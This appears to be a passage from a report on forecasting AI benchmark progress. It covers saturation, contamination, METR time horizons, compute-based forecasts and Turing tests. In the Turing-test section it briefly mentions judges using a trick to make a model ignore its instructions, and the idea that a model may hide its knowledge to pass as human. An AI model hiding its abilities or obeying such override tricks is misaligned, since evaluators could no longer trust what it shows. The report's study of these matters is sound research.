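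The 33 points between these forecasts come from elicitation, the team's term for the tools, prompts and extra attempts that developers give a model. The gap already existed when the team wrote, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's own simple tools, while the best public system known to use the model solved 62.2%. A forecaster who predicts the underlying model's ability perfectly can therefore still miss the score by about 30 points.

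The team also warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for models that use more computation while answering, a technique OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024.

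## Why tests reach their ceiling, and scales built to go further

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room on the test for forecasts further ahead. Most widely used tests reach their ceiling within a few years, so researchers have built scales that combine many of them.

### What counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that models can reach on it. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the test stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

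Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It divides the gap between them by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m), index = exp(−R²).

Here m is the square root of the number of questions. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The team counts 0.7 or more as high saturation.

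Suppose a test has 1,600 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 90%. Then m is 40, the square root of 1,600, R is 0.31 and the index is 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. If m were the full 1,600, R would be 1.98, just enough to make the difference statistically significant, and the index would be 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, although the ranking of tests hardly changed. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their headline count of 29 out of 60 language tests with high or very high saturation.

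A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among tests from the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added even if the scores stay the same.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 tests had secret questions, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Whether models chose from listed options or wrote their own answers also made no difference. Tests that experts built stayed further from their ceiling than others of the same age. One of the team's examples was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on its first version, according to the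 ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Steady progress on a bounded test

Saturation affects only the top of a test, but scores near the bottom can mislead a forecaster just as badly. Suppose that models improve steadily, and that each year multiplies their odds of answering correctly by four. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Starting from 0.2%, the scores would be:

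| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% | 11% | 34% | 67% | 89% | 97% | 99.2% |

The score rises by 3 points in the first two years, by 33 in the fifth year, and by 2 in the eighth. A forecaster with data from only the first two years would see almost no progress, and one with data from only the last two would think it had nearly stopped.

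*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to.

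The obvious remedy is to fit an S-curve, as Owen did in his backtest. But many S-curves fit the early points equally well. These three invented curves all start at 2% and reach 14% after 18 months:

| Months | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 92% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 18 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 24 | 24.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
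| 36 | 56.5% | 54.5% | 39.2% |
| Reaches 90% | after 4.4 years | after 5.5 years | never |

In the first 18 months, the curves never differ by more than 0.3 points. On a test with 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 14% by about 2.5 points, so the forecaster could not tell which curve was right. Even after two years, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

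Even when the ceiling is known to be 100%, small errors in the scores can change the forecast by 2.2 years. If the first score is 3% instead of 2% and the last is 12% instead of 14%, the curve reaches 90% after 5.7 years. If those scores are 1% and 16%, it reaches 90% after 3.5 years. Errors of this size are normal on a test with 200 questions.

Fits to real scores have the same weakness. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the record scores on five tests, using seven to ten records per test. The estimated ceiling was 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, it was 104%, which is impossible. The best fit for the other two, both mathematics tests, was a straight line, which would also eventually pass 100%.

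### Wrong answers in the key and leaked questions

Errors in a test's answer key create a false ceiling. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores only 90%. A forecaster might see scores level off there and conclude that progress had stopped, even though the errors in the key caused the plateau.

Such errors can be much more common than 10%. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, reports that the first version had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 40% of those in the hardest. Before combining FrontierMath scores with others, Epoch AI divides them by the highest possible score, as Finnveden did. If 43% of the problems are faulty, the highest possible score is 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%. The correction assumes that models never give the wrong answer that the key expects.

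Contamination creates false gains instead. Suppose that a fifth of a test's questions are in a new model's training text and the model has memorised the answers. If it can solve half of the other questions, it scores

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%,

Contamination, the leak of test questions into a model's training text, exaggerates progress when it first occurs and understates it afterwards. Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly and half of the rest. It scores 60%, which is 10 points too high. If the next model was trained on the same leaked questions and can solve 80% of the rest, it scores 84%, so a real gain of 30 points appears as 24.

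SWE-bench Verified has both flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. If those 82 are impossible to pass honestly, the ceiling is about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass even a faulty check, so a score well above 84% might reflect contamination rather than skill.

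Some ceilings may be permanent because the questions have no single right answer. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a maximum reliability set by how much of the answer the prompt determines. An arithmetic prompt determines the whole answer, but the quality of creative writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which training cannot supply. As evidence, he applies the index of Akhtar and colleagues to several kinds of test. The best models cluster well below the maximum score on most writing tests, while scores on the saturated mathematics tests are almost perfect. This is consistent with his theory, but the index cannot distinguish a permanent limit from a temporary one that a better model would exceed.

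### How long tests have lasted

GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, appeared in April 2018. By the middle of 2019, models had passed its estimated human score of 87.1. Its makers had already released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, with a human score of 89.8, which models passed in January 2021. Models may still differ above the human score, so passing it does not by itself saturate a test, but both tests had little room left above that score.

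Later tests used questions that most people cannot answer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives scores for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts from over 100 fields. The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| Test | Released | Progress of the best models |
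|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Passed the human score in mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Passed the human score in January 2021 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | From 75% in December 2024 to 85% in late 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | From 5% in early 2025 to 25% in late 2025 |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | July 2025 | From 5% at launch to 97.6% in September 2026 |

FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than language, but it shows how quickly a difficult test can become saturated. Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated 14 months after launch. Correcting faulty problems accounted for only a small part of the rise in scores. With 40% of the original problems faulty, a score of 5% is equivalent to about 8% on a clean test.

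Tests saturate so quickly that long forecasts are difficult. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so no single trend line covers many years. A forecast for 2035 may therefore have to predict scores on a test that has not been written yet.

### Joining tests into one scale

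Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimate how capable models are and how difficult tests are at the same time. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose for simplicity that α is 1 for every test. On an easy test, model P scores 30% and model Q scores 80%, so Q is 2.2 units more capable than P by the formula. On a harder test, Q scores 20% and model R scores 70%, which puts R another 2.2 units above Q. R is therefore about 4.5 units above P, although the two never took the same test. We can also calculate from Q's two scores that the harder test is 2.8 units more difficult than the easy one.

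In practice α differs from test to test, so the method needs many models evaluated on overlapping sets of tests. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande at zero, which put GPT-4 at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

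The team used a program to search for a change of pace, and it found one in April 2024. Capability had risen by 0.352 units a year before then and rose by 0.689 a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. This result needs some caution because the program also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, on simulated data in which progress never sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found a similar change in 2024 on its own scale, which makes a false alarm less likely here.

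Ho and colleagues also tested the method as a forecast, using only data up to September 2024 and extending the line through the next year. They chose that cutoff to make the test as hard as possible, because it fell just before OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier after that was a reasoning model. They describe the forecast as slightly too low.

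The error may look larger in months than in units. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and adding 0.352 units a year gives 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared with 2.65. At the old pace, models would have needed about 15 more months to reach 2.65.

The team extended the overall trend of 0.55 units a year to project a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. They noted that this could be too high if growth in computing power slows, or too low if AI systems help with research.

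Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 59 tests and 264 models. On this index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onwards. Public models have therefore kept improving at the faster pace of 2024, without another clear acceleration.

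Progress in unreleased models may have sped up again. In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, which uses its own version of the index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The result covers one company and depends on models that the public cannot test. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

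All of these results reduce a model's abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, so two models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in four tests for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that the second figure rests on just four models. If it is confirmed, a forecast of general capability will be less useful for predicting any particular skill, including language.

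### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR's scale, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a human. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks, it uses an estimate instead. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

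GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the scale. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model works for two hours.

METR found that the time horizon of the best models grows exponentially, so the rate is easiest to state as a doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised scale with 228 tasks instead of 170. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster might want to know when models will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

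167 × 60 / 320 ≈ 31, which is almost exactly five doublings.

The date then depends on which years the forecaster uses to measure the doubling time.

| Data used | Doubling time | Models reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | February 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 89 days per doubling, the low end moves the date to late April 2027 and the high end to October 2026. The choice of doubling time produces a wider range of dates.

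The doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. With the old set, it was 109 days for 2024 onwards. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress over the same years look faster. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon may also be unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

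This affects the fastest doubling time, 89 days. The horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 320 minutes. Between two and three of those doublings were in the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, a pace that would put the 167-hour task in June 2027. This is a rough estimate from two models, but it suggests that 89 days is too short for forecasts about long tasks.

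### What METR has measured since

The next measurements were high but very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Only weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. In that time, the fast trend would have raised the horizon to 9.7 hours and the slow trend to 7.0 hours. Both are inside the interval, so the result doesn't show which trend is right.

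The intervals are wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it has measured human times for only five of those. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it estimated the model's 50% success length at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

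Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut delays the date of a 167-hour horizon by about one month on the fast trend and two on the slow one. The correction hardly changed the doubling times. A chart by the writer Poleg, using METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days from 2023 onwards.

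A scale in hours has no fixed maximum, but each version can only measure up to the length of its longest tasks. Faulty tasks would also limit it. In notes on the scale's limitations, METR (2026) considers a horizon at 99% reliability instead of 50%. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve working with other people.

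Critics think the problem starts with much shorter tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too small and unrepresentative a group of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scale with OpenAI's data on real research work. The tasks that AI completes in that data are far shorter, and their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones. If that gap stayed constant, the trend would still be useful with a later starting date, but Naam reports that the gap is growing.

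In November 2026 METR extended the scale, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

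## Whether a human-level score shows general language competence

Leading models score close to the maximum on many tests, but the models that METR tried could not design a useful one. Premise 4 holds that a model that reaches the chosen score has the competence. To check this, a forecaster first has to settle what competence means, and people have used the word for three different achievements:

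- passing as human in conversation, so that a judge cannot tell the model from a person
- matching people's scores on a set of tests
- doing the language work that employers pay for, such as reporting or translating

A system can answer exam questions well and still do poorly at passing for a person. OpenAI's GPT-4o can answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. But in controlled experiments reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges took it for the human in only 21% of games when it had minimal instructions. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that can't answer any exam questions, for the human in 23%.

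Paid work also takes more than convincing writing. A model can write a news story that looks like a journalist's, but a journalist also has to find out what happened, decide which sources to trust and keep promises to them. Conversely, a system can do excellent work and be easy to recognise as a machine. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the example of a program that plays Go very well but unlike a human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that on websites where people vote for the better of two answers, voters can prefer a model that is obviously not human.

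The meaning of "human level" also depends on which humans are meant. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that it could mean the median human, the top tenth or everyone, and suggests describing progress by its effects on the world instead, starting with the automation of labour.

### Why prediction might require understanding

The best argument for premise 4 starts from the fact that predicting text accurately can require skills such as arithmetic. Suppose an invoice lists 17 chairs at $23.40 each and the total comes next. If a model can only narrow the total to between $100.00 and $999.99, and gives all 90,000 possible amounts equal probability, its loss on the correct total is about 16.5 bits. A model that can multiply gives $397.80 a high probability, so its loss is close to zero.

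The same applies to the last line of a proof or a character's reply to an insult. Having any skill that went into writing a text makes some of its words easier to predict. No further skill would improve a perfect predictor, so it would need all the knowledge and reasoning behind the text, or something equivalent. Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

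But it applies only to a perfect predictor. Any real model's error is above the entropy of the text, and the average error doesn't show which skills the model lacks.

### The dilemma over GPT-3

This became a practical problem in 2020, in the discussion of Omohundro's chart comparing GPT-3 with humans. Three claims seemed plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. Predicting text as well as people do requires knowledge and reasoning about as good as theirs.
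2. GPT-3 predicts text better than people do.
3. GPT-3 has much less common sense than people do.

One participant had worried that GPT-3's successors would reach human-level intelligence just by getting better at prediction. If GPT-3 already predicted better than people, there was much less reason for that worry, because even much later versions might still be incompetent at important things.

Branwen rejected claim 2 because the chart compared scores on different texts. He was right about the chart, but his defence failed in 2022, when Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models predict text better than people. Claim 1 is therefore false, and so is any forecast that treats people's average prediction error as the threshold for competence.

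Another participant suggested how a model could predict so well and understand so little. Much of the error in text comes from frequent patterns, such as choices of wording, that people ignore because they reveal little about what matters to them. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 tokens are routine and 10 depend on reasoning:

| | Surprise per routine token | Surprise per reasoning token | Average |
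|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 bits | 2.0 bits | 4.97 bits |
| Model | 4.0 bits | 8.0 bits | 4.04 bits |

The model's average is almost one bit lower than the person's, although the model gives the right reasoning token a probability of 1 in 256 and the person gives it 1 in 4. If the model learned to reason as well as the person does, its average would fall only to 3.98 bits. It could get the same improvement without learning to reason, by predicting routine tokens slightly better, at 3.94 bits each.

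This reply successfully defends the argument about perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor has to get the ten reasoning tokens right too. But a forecaster needs a score that some model will reach, so the reply doesn't successfully defend premise 4 for forecasting.

### How long a model's text can pass for a person's

In Barnett's later method, he and Besiroglu ask how much text a trained judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. This avoids comparing models with people's guesses. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", because a judge could use any weakness in the text to identify the model.

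The first step goes from prediction error to length. An ideal judge gains evidence against a model at a rate equal to its excess error. To be 90% sure, a judge who starts undecided needs odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats of evidence. For Llama 3.1 405B, with an excess of 0.076 nats per token, this takes

2.2 / 0.076 ≈ 29 tokens.

People notice much less than an ideal judge does, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this length by a "slowdown" factor, for which they had no measurements. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, which uses the method to forecast dates, takes the factor from an internal poll. The median answer was 53, and the middle 70% of answers were between about 10 and 290. With a factor of 53, a trained person would need about 1,500 tokens, or 1,100 words, to recognise text by Llama 3.1.

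The next step is to choose a length that would matter. Barnett and Besiroglu were trying to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and they thought that automating science could bring this about. Epoch AI therefore took the scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens on average, as its guide. A model could be that hard to recognise with an excess error of

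2.2 × 53 / 5,600 ≈ 0.021 nats per token.

Under the corrected scaling law, this takes about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. It also takes some 330 trillion training tokens, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate of all usable text. Barnett and Besiroglu used the law's original constants, which give a few times 10³⁰ operations.

The two guessed numbers matter far more than the constants. This table gives the operations needed under the corrected law for different slowdown factors and lengths, where 2,000 and 222,000 tokens are the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length:

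| Slowdown factor | 2,000 tokens | 5,600 tokens | 222,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 53 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| 290 | 1 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10³³ |

The lowest figure is less than GPT-3's training compute, and the highest is almost twenty orders of magnitude above it. The extremes are unlikely because each combines two unlikely guesses. Still, Barnett had criticised an earlier forecast by Cotra for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. To narrow his own range, he considered how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently and extrapolated from there to a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 methods.

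Epoch AI's model gets from compute to a date by projecting spending on training runs, the price of computing and improvements in methods. Spending starts at $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and grows until it reaches a limited share of world output. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

That median includes two adjustments. One lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs had already met without producing transformative AI. The other reduces high requirements, for example from 10³² operations to 10³⁰, because the method gives an upper bound and developers may find an easier route than imitating people. This reduction brings the date forward, and its size is a judgement.

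Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reports that changing the slowdown factor and the required length to values that seemed reasonable to the organisation moved the median a few decades later. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the method's real result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, which is a much weaker claim than an arrival date.

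### Objections to the method

Commenters on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* questioned whether a scaling law for web text applies to scientific papers. Barnett agreed that he needed better data. They also objected that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly might only repeat what is known. Barnett replied that models could already write original poems. This shows that models can do more than copy, but not that they can make new scientific claims that are correct, because a poem doesn't have to be true.

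Others pointed out that scientists learn from experiments as well as text. Barnett accepted this and said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts. From the start, he thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the alternatives were probably worse.

The slowdown factor also weakens the link between imitation and competence. An ideal judge is 90% sure that a model wrote a text after 2.2 nats of evidence, but a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 needs 53 times as much, or about 117 nats. In the example of routine and reasoning tokens, the model's loss was 6 bits (4.2 nats) higher than the person's at each failure of reasoning. A model could therefore fail at 28 such tokens in a single paper before the human judge was 90% sure, and one failure can ruin a proof.

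The method may also set the bar too high. Under the corrected law, ten times the compute only makes the stretch of text that is indistinguishable from human writing 1.5 times longer. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, finds a fivefold increase in the length of the tasks that models can complete. The two lengths have different units, and the post's fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73. Newer models also benefit from better methods, so compute may not explain the whole increase. But the difference between 1.5 and 5 is large enough to suggest that models can become useful for long tasks well before they can imitate people over long texts.

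### Turing tests with current models

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by imitation, and Jones and Bergen used the three-party version of his test. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The main experiments involved 126 students and 158 online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models had only minimal instructions to seem human, while others were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

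The researchers then repeated the test with 205 people and fifteen-minute games. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. The fifteen-minute results come from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a character to play | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with a character to play | not tested | 59% |
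| Llama 3.1 405B, with a character to play | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal instructions | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5's success rate is good evidence that models can pass as human in short chats. But the instructions alone doubled that rate without changing the network, so no one could have forecast the result from prediction error.

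By Barnett's standard, GPT-4.5's 73% is further from indistinguishable than Llama 3.1's 56%. If a model behaved exactly like a person, judges would choose it as the human half the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 far more often than that because they noticed a real difference and misread it. A judge who learned to pick the partner who seemed less human would have been right 73% of the time.

The games were also too short to test Barnett's method. In the fifteen-minute version, a typical conversation had 22 messages. If half of them came from the machine and averaged 15 tokens, the judge saw about 165 tokens of its writing. With a slowdown factor of 53, even a trained judge would need about 1,500 tokens to recognise Llama 3.1.

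Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute Turing test games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions. Lack of knowledge was also one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model may have to hide what it knows to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour, such as very fast arithmetic, is not human.

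Other formats are harder for machines, or at least give less conclusive results. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 73% of the spoken dialogues they judged. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models in three-minute group chats of four, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model given ten years of one researcher's private messages could imitate that researcher. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the model and the researcher, and identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and fairly good detection.

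### Human scores on tests

A human score on a language test can be a lower bar than it appears, because people disagree about unclear questions. Suppose a test has 80 clear questions, which everyone answers correctly, and 20 ambiguous ones, on which people match the answer key half the time. The average human score is 90%. A model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key might match it on 18 of the ambiguous questions and 72 of the clear ones. It would also score 90%, despite missing eight questions that everyone answers correctly.

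Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021. If passing it showed general language competence, models would have had that competence almost two years before ChatGPT, which few people would accept. The harder tests that followed don't settle the question either, because they measure specialist knowledge that most competent adults lack.

### From scores to paid work

Even a real gain in ability can make only a small difference to a job. Suppose a journalist spends a fifth of her time writing, and a model makes that part five times faster. She saves 16% of her working time. If she needs half of the saved time to check the model's text, she saves only 8%.

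Models also do worse in studies of real tasks than their test scores suggest. Some researchers build "digital twins", models that are given a person's survey answers and then respond to new questions in that person's place. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, in which each twin was based on more than 500 answers. The twins' new answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual, so a model can describe a population fairly well and still predict its members' answers poorly.

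Naam's comparison of METR's scale with real research work supports the same conclusion. But that evidence comes mostly from research and software, so it gives little indication of how large the gap is for translation or routine correspondence, where most of the work is producing the text.

### Whether models already have general competence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

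Johnson of UC San Diego describes an assessment based on increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much like the way we judge people. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Leading models meet the first two, and hardly any humans meet the third. This evidence is stronger than any single score, because coaching or leaked questions might explain success on one test but are less likely to explain success on many different ones.

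One critic objected that the article compares humans and models only by their output, even though we know that developers trained the models to predict tokens. How models were built matters for whether they have minds like ours, but it matters less for language competence, which is an ability to perform, unless the difference in construction makes them fail in different ways from humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing.

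The sceptics' best argument is that test results mean something different for models than for people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly hold an ordinary conversation without special instructions, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. GPT-4.5, however, had to be instructed to play a character before it could pass as human.

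## How forecasts of benchmark progress have turned out

Shakirov and Barnett each forecast alone, and neither gave probabilities for the possible scores on a test. Since 2021, several researchers have asked groups of people to give such probabilities for fixed dates. The answers can be checked separately for errors about the pace of progress and for overconfidence.

### A record on the last day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the four tests were MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

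| Test | Record in August 2021 | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 53.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both outcomes were in the far tails of the forecasts. On the other two tests, progress was somewhat faster than predicted for video recognition and somewhat slower for recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. Until then the record had stayed at about 7%. If the forecasts had been for one day earlier, the median would have been too high. The participants' main mistake was therefore to assign almost no probability to a sudden jump. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that there was some precedent for one. The best score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

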